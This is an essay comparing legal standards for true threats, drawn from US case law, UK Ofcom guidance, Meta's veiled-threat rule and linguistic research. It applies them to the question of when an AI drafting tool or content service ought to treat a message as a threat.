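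Supporters of the objective standard can correctly reply that their test allows warnings too, especially the version based on what a reasonable sender would foresee. Once the user has read a clear warning, the two standards will usually lead to the same decision. They can still lead to different decisions when the user sincerely but unreasonably believes that the warning is wrong. Under the recklessness standard, he gets the benefit of the doubt, and the recipient suffers if the user is mistaken.

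## The case for refusing only when there is intent to threaten

Under the intent standard, a speaker who knows his words might alarm someone is not making a threat unless he means them as one. A protester shouts that heads will roll at city hall, a comedian jokes about killing the president, and a rapper describes what he will do to a rival. All three can foresee that somebody will take the words badly. Because they don't mean their words as threats, a drafting tool that applied the intent standard would help them write.

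Justice Sotomayor noted in her concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman* decision that intent usually includes knowledge as well as purpose. The speaker doesn't have to plan any violence. A debt collector who cares only about the money, but knows his message will make the debtor fear a beating, intends to threaten him.

### Four cases about what the speaker meant

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), an 18-year-old facing the draft had made a remark about getting President Johnson in his sights. Watts was talking about police brutality in a small group that included an Army investigator. A jury convicted him of threatening the president, and an appeals court upheld the conviction by two votes to one. The U.S. Supreme Court called the remark "political hyperbole" and ordered an acquittal. It relied on the context and did not decide what intent a conviction required. An objective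 test could therefore reach the same result, provided that the people applying it understood political talk better than this jury did.

Charles Evers came closer to making a real threat. He was an official of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and led a boycott of white-owned stores in Claiborne County, Mississippi. In April 1969, within days of a fatal police shooting of a young Black man, he told a crowd "we're gonna break your damn neck" if they shopped at those stores. He also made a veiled threat, warning that the sheriff could not sleep with boycott violators at night. The merchants sued for years of lost business. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that these remarks "implicitly conveyed a sterner message" than social ostracism, but it still ruled for Evers. The speeches were mostly political appeals, the trial judge had found no violence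 after the 1969 speeches, and no other evidence showed that Evers had authorized or directly threatened violence.

Sotomayor argued that a recklessness standard would have reversed this result, since Evers must have seen some risk that people would feel threatened. The comparison is inexact because the justices relied on the law of incitement, and the plaintiffs were merchants seeking compensation for lost sales, not shoppers who feared violence. Recklessness also requires more than "some" risk. But the risk must be unjustifiable too, so jurors have to decide how worthwhile the speech was. Sotomayor doubted that juries in a polarized country should make that judgment about heated political speech.

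In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Virginia could punish cross burning if the person meant to intimidate someone. It described true threats as statements in which the speaker "means to communicate" an intent to commit violence. The case involved two incidents. In August 1998, Barry Black led a Ku Klux Klan rally that ended with a cross burning on private land, with the owner's permission. Three months earlier, elsewhere in Virginia, Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara had tried to burn a cross in the yard of James Jubilee, a Black neighbor who had asked about gunfire behind Elliott's home.

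Virginia had also let jurors infer that intent from the burning of a cross alone. Four justices rejected this inference because it ignored the difference between burning a cross at a rally and burning one on a neighbor's lawn, and Black's conviction was overturned. A woman who watched his rally from a nearby lawn testified that the speeches scared her and the burning cross made her feel terrible. A rule that protects people who did not mean to frighten anyone provides no remedy for that kind of fear.

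Courts then disagreed about whether "means to communicate" required an intent to threaten. According to *“True Threats” and the Issue of Intent*, a 2006 note in the *Virginia Law Review*, the same statement could be constitutionally protected in one jurisdiction and grounds for criminal charges in another.

After his wife left him in 2010, Anthony Elonis began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie. He adapted a comedy sketch about whether it is legal to say you want to kill the president, replacing the president with his wife and adding accurate details about her house. When she obtained a protective order, he asked in verse whether it was "thick enough to stop a bullet". He often posted disclaimers calling the lyrics fictitious, and told another user the writing was therapeutic. The prosecutor told jurors that "it doesn't matter what he thinks", and they convicted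 him on four of five counts.

*Elonis v. United States* (2015) overturned the convictions. The federal statute mentioned no state of mind, but Chief Justice Roberts applied the old principle that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal". Purpose or knowledge would be enough for a conviction. The Court did not decide whether recklessness would also be enough, and it did not address the First Amendment. It took up those issues later in *Counterman*.

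Elonis is a difficult example for supporters of the intent standard, because his wife feared for her life and anyone can add a disclaimer. But the Court ruled only that his state of mind mattered. It did not accept his explanation, and a properly instructed jury could still have weighed the disclaimers against his accurate description of the house.

### Single remarks and repeated contact

Sotomayor would have required intent for single statements, but she accepted recklessness for stalking. She pointed out that a stalker's words may not matter, since he can frighten someone by calling repeatedly and hanging up. The First Amendment also gives less protection to a person who forces messages on an unwilling recipient. And someone is much less likely to break the law by accident through repeated unwanted contact than through one angry post. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking*, a *California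 Law Review* article, adds that prosecutors dropped a charge based on threats before Counterman's trial.

She was more worried about people like a high school student who sends a classmate violent lyrics or repeats language from an online forum without thinking. In an example from Popehat, a mother in Canada read a young man's trash talk on a gaming forum. Under the recklessness standard, it is unclear whether he had to consider how she would react or only how other gamers would. The intent standard largely avoids this problem, because jurors would ask what he was trying to tell the people he was writing for.

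Requiring intent may also add less to prosecutors' burden than it seems. Popehat notes that proving recklessness already involves many of the same difficulties, and Sotomayor observed that juries infer intent from words and conduct every day. As a compromise, she suggested that courts that have to use recklessness borrow the demanding version from libel law, which would require the speaker to have had a high degree of awareness that the message was probably threatening.

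Her distinction suits a drafting tool fairly well. If a user mentions that his former girlfriend has blocked his other number, a request for one more message to her, even a friendly one, deserves less benefit of the doubt than a request for a single furious post about the city council.

### When the user states the purpose

Recipients and platforms have to guess what the sender meant, but a user may tell a drafting tool outright, for example by writing, "I want her scared, but I need to be able to say I was just being nice."

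When a user has said that a message is meant to frighten its recipient, intent is the easiest of the three standards to apply. The tool doesn't have to predict how the recipient would read the message or estimate whether there is a substantial risk that she would take it as a threat. It should decline even if the requested text is as mild as a birthday greeting. A tool that applied the objective standard might write that greeting, because nothing in the conversation explains why it would frighten her.

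The wish for deniability is especially strong evidence of intent to threaten. Someone who wants the reader to notice the menace and everyone else to miss it is asking for a veiled threat. Someone with an innocent meaning wants the reader to understand it, and may even ask the tool to make sure the message doesn't sound like a threat. The tool should help with that, because it is a request for clarity.

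However, a user can say they want to frighten someone without wanting to threaten them. A tenants' group may want its landlord to worry about a lawsuit, and a campaigner may want a senator to fear losing her seat. The tool needs to identify what the user wants the reader to fear. People also exaggerate to chatbots. A student who says she is going to kill her roommate and asks for a note about the dishes is probably no more dangerous than Watts was.

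The user's purpose can also justify helping with text that sounds alarming. A playwright may need a frightening letter from one character to another. A tool that judged only the wording would refuse or tone it down, while one that considered her intent would write the letter she needs.

### What the law requires of a helper

The tool would only be helping the user make a threat, so the law of complicity, which covers people who help others commit wrongs, is a guide to when the tool should refuse.

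In US criminal law, a person who aids a crime is generally guilty only if he takes an active step to further it and wants it to succeed. Knowing about the crime is not enough. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI, illustrates the difference with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, removed explicit language from prostitution ads and coached advertisers on rewording them. Prosecutors used this as evidence that the site's managers meant to promote prostitution, and won convictions. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings that their sales were illegal, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

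In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar ideas to a civil lawsuit. The family of a man who died in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the Islamic State, which used their platforms for recruiting and fundraising. The statute covered anyone who aided an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Court read this as requiring conscious and blameworthy participation in the attack itself. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weaker evidence of one calls for stronger evidence of the other.

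The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They had treated the Islamic State much like any other user, and their recommendation algorithms sorted its videos like everything else. In a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court compared them to phone companies whose customers arrange drug deals. According to *Reading Minds* (Mentzer, 2025), the decision ultimately depended on the principle that people are not usually liable for failing to act. Judges still apply this reasoning strictly. In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected claims that companies behind Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had aided the October 7 attacks on Israel, because general knowledge that help was reaching a terrorist organization was not enough.

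A drafting tool is more like Backpage's editors than like a phone company. It writes particular words for a particular user, which is an action, and a substantial one if it writes the whole message. If a user gives it an open threat and asks for a version he can deny, it does almost exactly what those editors did. The company that runs the tool is in a different position if it knows only that some of its many users will try to write threats. That kind of general knowledge did not make Twitter liable.

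The mental side of complicity is harder to apply to a chatbot. It has no stake in whether a neighbor gets frightened, so it makes little sense to ask whether it wants the threat to succeed. But the contents of the conversation are a rough equivalent of knowledge. Once the user has typed that he wants to scare his neighbor, the tool has the information that would make a human ghostwriter a knowing helper, and its designers can require it to refuse at that point. The Court's balancing of knowledge against assistance is also useful, since a tool that writes the entire message can reasonably decline on weaker signs of a bad purpose than one that only corrects the spelling.

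Complicity law governs what a helper must know about someone else's wrong, so it does not establish that intent is the right test for the user. Under *Counterman*, a state can punish a person who threatens someone recklessly. Civil liability for aiding also requires that someone commit the wrong, but a drafting tool has to help or refuse before anyone has sent anything.

### Users who give no reason or a false one

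Many users don't say why they want a message. Suppose someone asks only for a text telling his ex that he saw her new car outside her office. The tool has almost no direct evidence of intent, so it would write the text under a strict version of the standard. It can ask why he wants to send it, but he can easily lie. All three standards are vulnerable to a lie about the recipient, such as "we're still good friends", and the intent standard is also vulnerable to a lie about his purpose.

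Critics can fairly say that this test rewards people who hide their purpose. A model would refuse an angry user who blurts out that he wants revenge but draft the message for a calculating user who keeps that motive to himself. Users would also learn what not to say, so the statements of intent that make the standard easy to apply would become rarer.

Supporters can reply that proving intent doesn't require a confession. In 1805 an English court accepted that the contents of a threatening letter could show what the sender intended, although other evidence could rebut the inference. UK rules for online services also let moderators infer intent. A drafting tool can look for real details in supposed fiction, since a song about a jealous man doesn't need a living woman's street address, and Elonis's comedy sketch didn't need an accurate description of his wife's house. The conversation history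 can be just as informative, for example if a user asked earlier how to find out where a coworker lives, or rejects every plain version of his complaint and keeps asking for the ominous line back.

This reply works well when there is history to examine but is weaker when the tool has only the wording. The four justices in *Black* would not let a burning cross prove intent by itself, and the Court in *Claiborne Hardware* said that Evers's speeches could only have corroborated other evidence. Those limits protect people from prison and ruinous damages, so a tool that declines to write something can act on less evidence. But if it infers intent whenever the words would alarm a reasonable reader, it is in effect applying the objective standard.

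Clear evidence of intent to threaten is a good reason to refuse, even if the text looks harmless. Requiring such evidence for every refusal is much harder to defend, because the tool would then have to write an alarming message for anyone who didn't say why they wanted it.

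## The case for a standard made for services instead of courts

The main argument for giving online services their own standard is that they have less time and evidence than courts and impose lighter penalties. A court can spend months deciding whether one person's messages were threats, and it can send that person to prison. A service has to judge posts in bulk, cannot question anyone under oath, and can at most delete the post and close the account. If it had to prove intent the way prosecutors do, it would leave up nearly every veiled threat. But it still has to consider context, or it would delete a great many jokes.

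Section 192 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* sets a test for services, and Ofcom explains how to apply it in guidance updated in June 2026. Meta devised a different test for its own platforms. AI companies have also published rules, but most are vaguer.

### Section 192 step by step

Section 192 applies when a service has to decide whether content is illegal in order to meet its duties under the Act. One of these duties is to take down illegal content swiftly once the service knows about it.

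The service first asks whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone did what an offence forbids, such as sending a message that conveys a threat of death. It then asks whether it has reasonable grounds to infer the state of mind that the offence requires. If the answer to both questions is yes, the service must treat the content as illegal unless it also has reasonable grounds to infer that a defence could succeed.

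The low threshold therefore also helps speakers somewhat. A service can infer a threat from evidence too weak for a conviction, but it can also accept a defence without proof. A complainant's bare suspicion is not enough to infer a threat, and Ofcom reminds services that only a UK court's ruling on whether content is illegal binds them.

Whether a service has reasonable grounds depends on what it can see. Section 192 refers to all relevant information that is "reasonably available", and makes the service's size and capacity particularly relevant, along with whether people, software or both do the judging. For a possible threat, Ofcom lists the post itself, enough of the preceding messages to show what kind of conversation it was, any customs of that part of the site that the service already knows about, and anything a complainant has supplied. For privacy reasons, moderators should read no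 more of the thread than they need. A moderator looking at "I know where you live" would normally see the argument above it and the recipient's complaint, but not what the sender told his friends.

A service's finding that content is illegal has no criminal consequences for the person who posted it. Except in cases of child sexual abuse, the service doesn't have to tell the police. This is the best justification for the lower threshold, although losing an account can be serious for someone who earns a living from it.

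### How the sender's state of mind drops out

On paper, section 192 keeps the mental element that prosecutors have to prove. For threats, Ofcom's guidance makes it almost disappear.

One offence is enough to make content illegal, so Ofcom tells services to start with whichever is simplest to establish. For threats, it chooses the broadest, section 38 of the Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010, which covers threatening behaviour likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm. Services can apply this Scottish offence even when they, the sender and the recipient are all in England, because the Online Safety Act makes location irrelevant to whether content is illegal.

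The Scottish offence, section 38, requires intent or recklessness. But Ofcom advises that if a reasonable person would be likely to suffer fear or alarm, the service will also have reasonable grounds to infer the sender's state of mind. The standard is therefore objective in effect, because considering the sender's state of mind never changes the result. Older offences are more demanding. Under an 1861 statute, a threat to kill can be implied, but the sender must intend the other person to fear that someone will carry it out. A service that has already found the message illegal under section 38 does not have to consider that intent.

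Ofcom's reasonable person is not unusually sensitive, but the target's characteristics count, since someone who is threatened because of her race or disability is more likely to feel threatened. A complaint does not prove that a reasonable person would be afraid. It also matters whether the sender could realistically carry out the threat. Ofcom gives the example of a specific threat of violence from someone who evidently knows where the target is. The only specific defence is that the behavior was reasonable, which would normally protect a creditor who threatens to sue over a real debt.

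If a threatening post seems unlikely to cause fear or alarm, the service considers whether it could cause harassment or distress under English public order law, where the poster's awareness still matters. Ofcom would let a service infer that awareness when most people would very obviously find the post threatening and the poster put it somewhere with a wide reach. The inference is weaker on a forum where the only likely readers post similar things themselves.

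### Jokes and front doors

A test this close to the objective standard could easily lead services to treat dark humor as a threat, and Ofcom repeatedly warns against this. Friends send each other mock threats, and a joke in poor taste is not necessarily unlawful. Moderators should consider the relationship between the two people and allow for slang and switching between dialects or languages. Ofcom accepts that services will sometimes get it wrong, and that nobody will ever be sure what the writers of some posts were thinking.

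Veiled threats can cause the opposite problem, since the post may look harmless to everyone but the target. In Ofcom's example, a woman's abusive former partner posts a picture of a front door, and she may understand that he has found her new home. Ofcom deals with this under harassment, which requires at least two related incidents, though some may happen offline. The English offence covers a person who ought to have known that his conduct was harassment, so it too has an objective element.

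A service will probably need to hear from the woman, or from someone acting for her, before it can draw the inference. Ofcom lets the service give weight to a complaint from her or from a domestic abuse organization. But an abuser can file complaints too, and Ofcom warns that malicious reports may be more common in cases of harassment and controlling behavior.

### Bots, helpers and chatbots

Ofcom says bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". Under section 192, services must consider the conduct and state of mind of the person who controls the bot, or who may be assumed to control it if the service doesn't know who that is. This works well for a bot programmed to send abuse, but it is awkward to apply to the landlord whose AI agent texted a tenant about her children's school, since he controls the agent but never saw the text. If a similar message appeared on a social network, Ofcom's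 shortcut for threats would probably let the service infer his state of mind from the tenant's likely alarm.

The Act also covers content that encourages or assists a threat. The helper must either intend to assist the offence or believe that it will be committed, and the offence must not already be over. Ofcom gives the example of instructions for secretly monitoring a partner's messages or movements. A public forum post that reworded a stranger's threat to make it deniable might also qualify. Belief alone can be enough, whereas US criminal law generally requires a helper to want the crime to succeed, so the British rule is easier to apply to a ghostwriter who doesn't care what happens.

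Most requests to a chatbot seem to fall outside these duties. Ofcom's guidance covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people encounter what other users post. A chatbot that drafts a text for one person to send from his own phone is neither. A chatbot that also searches the web or lets users share its output with one another may be covered for those functions. If the user posts the draft on a social network, the network has to judge it like any other post. An AI company could therefore adopt section 192's approach for ordinary drafting, but it probably doesn't have to.

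### Meta's two signals

Meta's rule requires both a threat signal and a context signal for a veiled threat, a requirement with no equivalent in the three court standards. The threat signal is in the post itself, such as a reference to past violence, a coded statement made in retaliation, or a threatening call to action. The context signal comes from outside the post, for example from a local expert.

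Meta's stated aim is to prevent violence off its platforms, so the rule is largely about whether someone could get hurt. It also gives some weight to the target's fear, because a target's report can supply the context signal. Neither of the rule's two signals directly concerns what the poster meant.

Meta lets only specialist teams apply the rule. It doesn't instruct the reviewers who handle reports in bulk to look for veiled threats and pass them on, so one will probably stay up unless someone with the right contacts brings it to the specialists.

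### Three posts that Meta misjudged

The Oversight Board is a body outside Meta's management whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. In cases about veiled threats, it has overturned Meta's decisions to remove content as well as its decisions to leave content up.

In October 2020 someone posted a meme in a Facebook group for Indian Muslims. It showed a character from a Turkish television series with a sheathed sword, and the Hindi text said the sword should be drawn if a "kafir" (non-believer) spoke against the Prophet. Hashtags called President Emmanuel Macron of France the devil and urged a boycott of French goods. Facebook removed the post as a veiled threat to non-Muslims. A majority of the Oversight Board wanted it restored because they read it as criticism of Macron's response to religiously motivated violence, and they noted that a boycott is not necessarily violent. A minority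 thought it threatened a violent response to blasphemy. The text alone supports either reading, which is a good reason to require some evidence from outside the post.

Outside evidence can also mislead, as a case from London shows. In January 2022 an Instagram account promoted a new song by the rapper Chinx (OS) with a 21-second clip. The song was drill, a kind of rap in which performers often boast about violence. The Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review every post containing the track because it might provoke gang retaliation. Meta decided that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and removed the clip, along with 52 other posts by hand and 112 more automatically. The rapper permanently lost his account.

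The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) accepted that the old shooting was a threat signal but found too little evidence that the song would lead to harm now. The police had both reported the song and supplied the context used against it. Meta had misunderstood the slang, taking a word for a gun to mean cannabis and a word for "shot" to mean "high". According to corrected police figures, all 992 requests the force made to social media and streaming companies over one year concerned drill, which is especially popular with young Black people in Britain. The companies removed content in 879 cases.

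The third case, from Peru, is closest to the usual idea of a veiled threat. In July 2024 a member of La Resistencia, a group known for attacking activists and journalists, posted a photograph of the human rights lawyer Jennie Dador Tozzini that had been altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. The caption accused non-governmental organizations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. A reviewer left the post up. Meta later defended that decision, arguing that the picture was political criticism and meant she had "blood on her hands".

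The Oversight Board rejected this explanation in a unanimous 2025 decision, *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*. Her hands were not in the picture, and the blood appeared to come from a head wound. The post singled her out and accused groups like hers of wrongdoing, which satisfied the threat signal. The context came from La Resistencia's record of attacks and a warning from one of the outside organizations that Meta relies on to report dangerous content. Meta had not carried out its full review for veiled threats because it had already disabled the account for another reason.

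Meta told the Oversight Board that it didn't track how many posts it reviewed as possible veiled threats, so the board couldn't tell how often Meta missed such threats. The board asked for an annual accuracy assessment covering threats against human rights defenders that Meta wrongly leaves up and political speech that it wrongly takes down.

The board picks cases that raise difficult questions, so these three don't show Meta's overall error rate. They suggest that the two-signal rule works only as well as Meta's search for the second signal. In London, Meta relied too heavily on one source, and in Peru it ignored evidence that was easy to find.

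### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" but do not define these terms. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy also prohibits using its products to intimidate, bully or harass people.

This wording is hard to match to a legal standard, and a company could enforce either policy with any of the three tests. A ban on using a service *for* threats suggests the intent standard, because it concerns the user's purpose. "Intimidation" can describe either what the writer wants or how the reader feels. Neither list specifies whether an outwardly polite message with a menacing implication counts.

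OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a stated intention to do harm as a sufficient reason to refuse an otherwise ordinary request in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, gives the example of someone who asks how to buy a steak knife. The model should answer unless the person adds that he wants to kill his father. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, has a similar example about whittling a knife.

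The knife examples are less helpful when the user gives no reason. For such requests, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message, which makes the decision depend more on overall risk than on one person's intent. OpenAI wants more capable models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Those values suggest that a model should consider both the user's purpose and the recipient's safety, but they don't settle which should take priority when a user innocently asks for a line that will frighten someone.

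### Classifiers that read a written policy

A company that wants a more definite rule can now write one in ordinary language and have a classifier apply it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run. It reads a written policy and the content to be judged, works through how the policy applies, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. The company can change the rule by editing the policy. Older moderation classifiers learn a rule from thousands of labeled examples, so changing it usually means labeling new examples and retraining.

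The three legal standards could therefore become three rival policies for the same classifier.

| Standard | What the policy would tell the classifier to flag | What the classifier would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A message that a reasonable person who knew the context would take as a threat of violence | The message and some facts about the relationship |
| Recklessness | The same kind of message, when the writer appears to have noticed the risk and gone ahead anyway | Also the writer's reply to a warning, or earlier complaints from the recipient |
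| Intent | Any message, however mild, that the writer appears to want the recipient to take as a threat, or to know she will | The writer's stated purpose, or behavior that reveals it |

"Reasonable grounds to infer" has no row because it concerns the classifier's required level of confidence. A company could add the phrase to any of these policies, along with a check for defences such as a genuine debt. Section 192 is therefore less of an alternative to the three court standards than it first appears, because a company that adopts its threshold must still choose what the classifier should detect.

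A company could run a few thousand past requests through all three policies and ask people to read the ones where the verdicts differ. This would measure how often the choice of standard matters, which is hard to work out from court cases.

A classifier that sees only the message lacks the facts it needs to apply the recklessness and intent policies. It may then judge by how ominous the wording is, as it would under the objective policy, or it may flag almost nothing. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one that works from a policy. Working through a policy also takes more computing than running a simple classifier, so a large service might do it only for messages that a simpler filter has already picked out.

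### Appeals, published rules and error audits

Critics object that private rules lack the protections of a court, where a defendant can hear the evidence, answer it and appeal. A company can write a vague rule, apply it in secret and delete speech that no court would punish. The Act may encourage this, because it requires services to remove illegal content but gives Ofcom no power to make them carry lawful posts.

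Supporters reply that services can have their own safeguards, suited to their smaller penalties and larger number of decisions. The Act requires services to have complaints procedures and to pay particular regard to lawful expression. A company can also publish its rules, offer appeals and audit its mistakes.

Meta's record on appeals is poor in these cases. Users normally could not appeal a decision by its specialist teams. The person who posted the drill clip could appeal only because Meta made a mistake, and the ordinary reviewer who received the appeal restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second request from the police, Meta took it down again. The Oversight Board eventually agreed with the reviewer. In the Peru case, Meta automatically closed the appeal without anyone looking at the post again.

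Publishing the rules has gone better than auditing how they are applied. After the sword case, the Oversight Board urged Facebook to publish its criteria for veiled threats. In 2022 the requirement for two signals was still in internal guidance, but by 2025 it was in Meta's public policy. The request for an annual accuracy assessment suggests that auditing was much less developed to begin with. Without figures for both wrongful removals and missed threats, outsiders cannot tell whether a service removes too much or too little.

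Going to court is not always better for the target of a threat. In the Oversight Board's *It Felt Like Justice. It Was The First Fair Decision I'd Received*, Dador said that the threat had caused her anxiety and isolation, and that her family had pressed her to leave her job. Her criminal complaint was still under investigation after two years, and the process had involved a forensic medical examination. The board ruled sooner, but Meta had already disabled the account, so the ruling mainly affected copies of the post and future cases. She has since submitted the ruling in her criminal case.

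A chatbot's refusal is harder to appeal in the usual sense because there is no deleted post to restore. The user can argue with the chatbot immediately, but the same system then reviews its own decision. An AI company could let users send a refusal to a human reviewer, with the conversation attached. It could also have people check samples of both the chatbot's refusals and the messages it wrote. Checking only the refusals would uncover complaints and demand letters the chatbot should have written, but would miss the threats it wrote because it failed to recognize them.

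## What linguists have found about recognizing indirect threats

People who check a chatbot's output for missed threats have to be able to recognize a threat. So do jurors, because a court normally has to decide that a message conveys a threat before it considers what the sender realized or intended. Courts tend to assume that people can do this. The linguist Peter Gingiss objected in 1986 that it was not enough for speakers and hearers to "know a threat when they hear one", and he thought courts would have to deal with the problem of veiled threats. Linguists have since analyzed how veiled threats work, collected well over a thousand real threats and played recordings to panels of listeners.

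### A remark in a police cell

In 2012 a crown court tried a man over what he said in a police cell. While arguing with a custody officer who would not release him, he said, "I will do summat [something] about it when I get out", and added that it wouldn't be "with guns or anything like that". Prosecutors accused him of repeating an earlier, unrecorded threat to kill.

Read literally, the remark rules out guns and leaves open everything else, including a formal complaint. The officer testified that the man's behavior, the circumstances and his aggressive tone of voice all pointed to a serious threat. If the man really had threatened to kill someone, the remark sounds like a promise to do it another way. If he hadn't, the same wording could be an angry man's way of saying that he wouldn't let the matter drop.

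Tompkinson began studying spoken threats after Dominic Watt, the phonetician who became his supervisor, told him about the case. The two men realized that neither could say what makes a tone of voice threatening, though at first it had seemed unremarkable that a threat would be made in such a tone.

### How a sentence threatens without naming a harm

Linguists treat a threat as a speech act, which is something a person does by speaking, such as promising or apologizing. The philosopher John Searle grouped threats with promises because both concern what the speaker is going to do. Unlike a promised act, a threatened one is meant to harm the listener rather than help them.

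Searle also explained how people perform one speech act by means of another. "Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but listeners understand it as a request. A request only makes sense if the listener is able to do what the speaker wants, so asking about that ability brings the request to mind. Gingiss applied the same reasoning to threats. Someone who says "This gun is loaded" mentions only his ability to shoot, and the listener infers the threat.

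To use this method, linguists need a list of the conditions that make something a threat. Bruce Fraser proposed three in 1998. The speaker must express an intention to do something, or to have someone else do it, must express a belief that the result will be bad for the other person, and must intend to intimidate that person by making the intention known. Because of the third condition, Fraser's definition resembles the intent standard. He thought it "virtually impossible" to be certain when someone had made a threat.

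Christensen disagreed and revised the list using written threats from Danish court cases. In her version, the message is about a future act that the speaker seems able to bring about and the target does not want, and the speaker at least appears to mean it. The message as a whole must count as an attempt to intimidate. The speaker doesn't have to plan any harm, because a bluff can frighten people too.

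A veiled threat usually mentions one of these conditions and leaves the target to infer the others. Some of the Danish messages referred only to a coming event. Others hinted that the sender was able to cause harm, through access to the target, fighting skills or a weapon. Christensen illustrates the use of a weapon with a 2018 tweet in which Donald Trump told North Korea's leader that his own nuclear button was bigger and worked. A few of the Danish messages stressed how unwelcome the outcome would be, as in "You'll get a nasty surprise tonight!" Senders rarely insisted that they were serious, and none admitted to trying to intimidate anyone.

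One of the shortest messages, "2 hours left" in translation, came from a man who was stalking a woman and texted her every day or two. It names no act, but it refers to a future time, so it meets the condition that a threat concern something still to come. His other texts spoke of waiting for her and "getting" her, which suggested that he could reach her, and she clearly did not want him to. His persistence made him seem serious, and the countdown had no obvious purpose except to frighten her. Christensen suggests that it could have pointed to an unwanted meeting or even an attempted kidnapping.

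Only the first step of that analysis depends on the text. If a friend with concert tickets had sent the same words, the analysis would have stopped there. Christensen's conditions are therefore a good guide to what context to look for, but they can't replace that context.

They may also work less well than the Danish cases suggest. Christensen analyzed 68 messages from 22 cases, about three-quarters of them veiled, and found most of them fairly easy to explain as threats. But courts had already treated all of them as threats. She acknowledged that researchers would also need messages that courts had dismissed or police had never investigated. Without those, nobody can tell how often the same analysis would misclassify an innocent remark as a threat.

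Experts can also disagree about a particular remark. In one American case, Don Tyner asked Vernon Hyde, "How's David?", referring to Hyde's son. An FBI analyst testifying for the prosecution considered this a serious threat, but a linguist testifying for the defense argued that the structure of the conversation and its context made it an ordinary question. According to Fraser, the court took it as a serious threat.

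Tompkinson explains such disputes by distinguishing between making a threat and communicating one. A speaker makes a threat if he means his remark as one, even if the listener misses it, and communicates a threat if the listener takes the remark as one, even if the speaker didn't mean it that way. Tyner's prosecutors argued that both had happened, while the defense argued that Hyde had misunderstood. The intent standard tests whether the speaker made a threat. The objective standard is closer to testing whether he communicated one, but it replaces the actual listener with a reasonable one.

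### When it pays to veil a threat

Christensen takes the idea of plausible deniability from the psychologist Steven Pinker and his colleagues Martin Nowak and James Lee, who explained it in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008). They imagine a driver stopped by a police officer for a traffic offense. If the driver offers nothing, he gets a ticket. If he openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer lets him go but an honest one arrests him. If he only hints at a bribe, a corrupt officer still lets him go, but an honest one who suspects what he means can't prove it and just writes the ticket.

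A threat works a little differently because its target does not want to cooperate. The sender of a veiled threat relies on the target knowing more than outsiders do. The target knows their shared history and understands the message, while a police officer or juror may see only the words.

Suppose that a sender gains 10 points if he frightens the target and loses 50 if he is punished. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that a veiled threat frightens fewer people but is much harder to punish.

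| What he sends | Chance that the target is frightened | Chance of punishment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A direct threat | 100% | 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| A veiled threat | 70% | 5% | 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 |

With these figures, a veiled threat is his best option, followed by silence and then a direct threat. Veiling the threat lowers his expected gain by 3 points, because some targets will miss the meaning, but it lowers his expected punishment by 12.5 points. In general, a veiled threat is the best option when veiling reduces the expected punishment by more than it reduces the expected gain, and the remaining gain is still larger than the remaining punishment.

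The chance of punishment depends partly on the legal test. If courts look at the whole relationship and the chance of punishing a veiled threat rises from 5% to 15%, the sender's expected result falls to −0.5 and he does better to send nothing. An objective standard that includes what the recipient knew narrows the knowledge gap the sender relies on, while a test that looks only at the words does not.

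Under the model, someone who expects to escape punishment should also threaten openly. If the chance of punishment is 4% for a direct threat and 1% for a veiled one, the direct threat is worth 8 points and the veiled one 6.5. Real senders don't always behave this way. Most threats that reach investigators and professional threat assessors are anonymous, yet the largest collection of written threats from such assessors consists mostly of veiled ones. People probably have other reasons for veiling threats besides deniability. Christensen points out that an unnamed harm can be more frightening than a named one because the target imagines it. This effect would raise the 70% in the table.

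### Collections of real threats

The forensic linguist Tammy Gales compiled that collection and published her analysis in 2010. It contains 470 written threats by 139 authors, totaling about 152,000 words. Police forces, employers and others had referred the threats to a private firm that assesses them. Gales counted the grammatical features that show a writer's attitude and certainty, such as "will" and "may", and compared the threats with 556 harmless texts.

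For *Register variation in malicious forensic texts*, Nini (2017) assembled 104 threatening, abusive or defamatory texts dating from 1937 to 2013, mostly from old FBI files. Fifty-one of them contained threats. A computer program measured 67 features of each text, including pronouns, verb tenses and relative clauses.

Muschalik (2018), in *The form of threats*, took 301 threats from American judicial opinions and recorded whether each one set a condition, referred to the future, used a violent verb, mentioned a weapon or contained swearing. The threats tended to be either extremely explicit or extremely vague, and she concluded that there was no standard way of making a threat. Many of the spoken threats were a judge's retelling, so the exact words may be unreliable.

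Tompkinson avoided that problem by working from recordings. With Gales, Watt and a group of students, he gathered 978 spoken threats from YouTube, news stories and social media. The threats average 11 words, and men made about 80% of them.

| Collection | Threats | Source | Share labeled indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gales | 470 written | Cases referred to a threat assessment firm | 62% |
| Nini | 51 written | Mainly FBI files | 59% |
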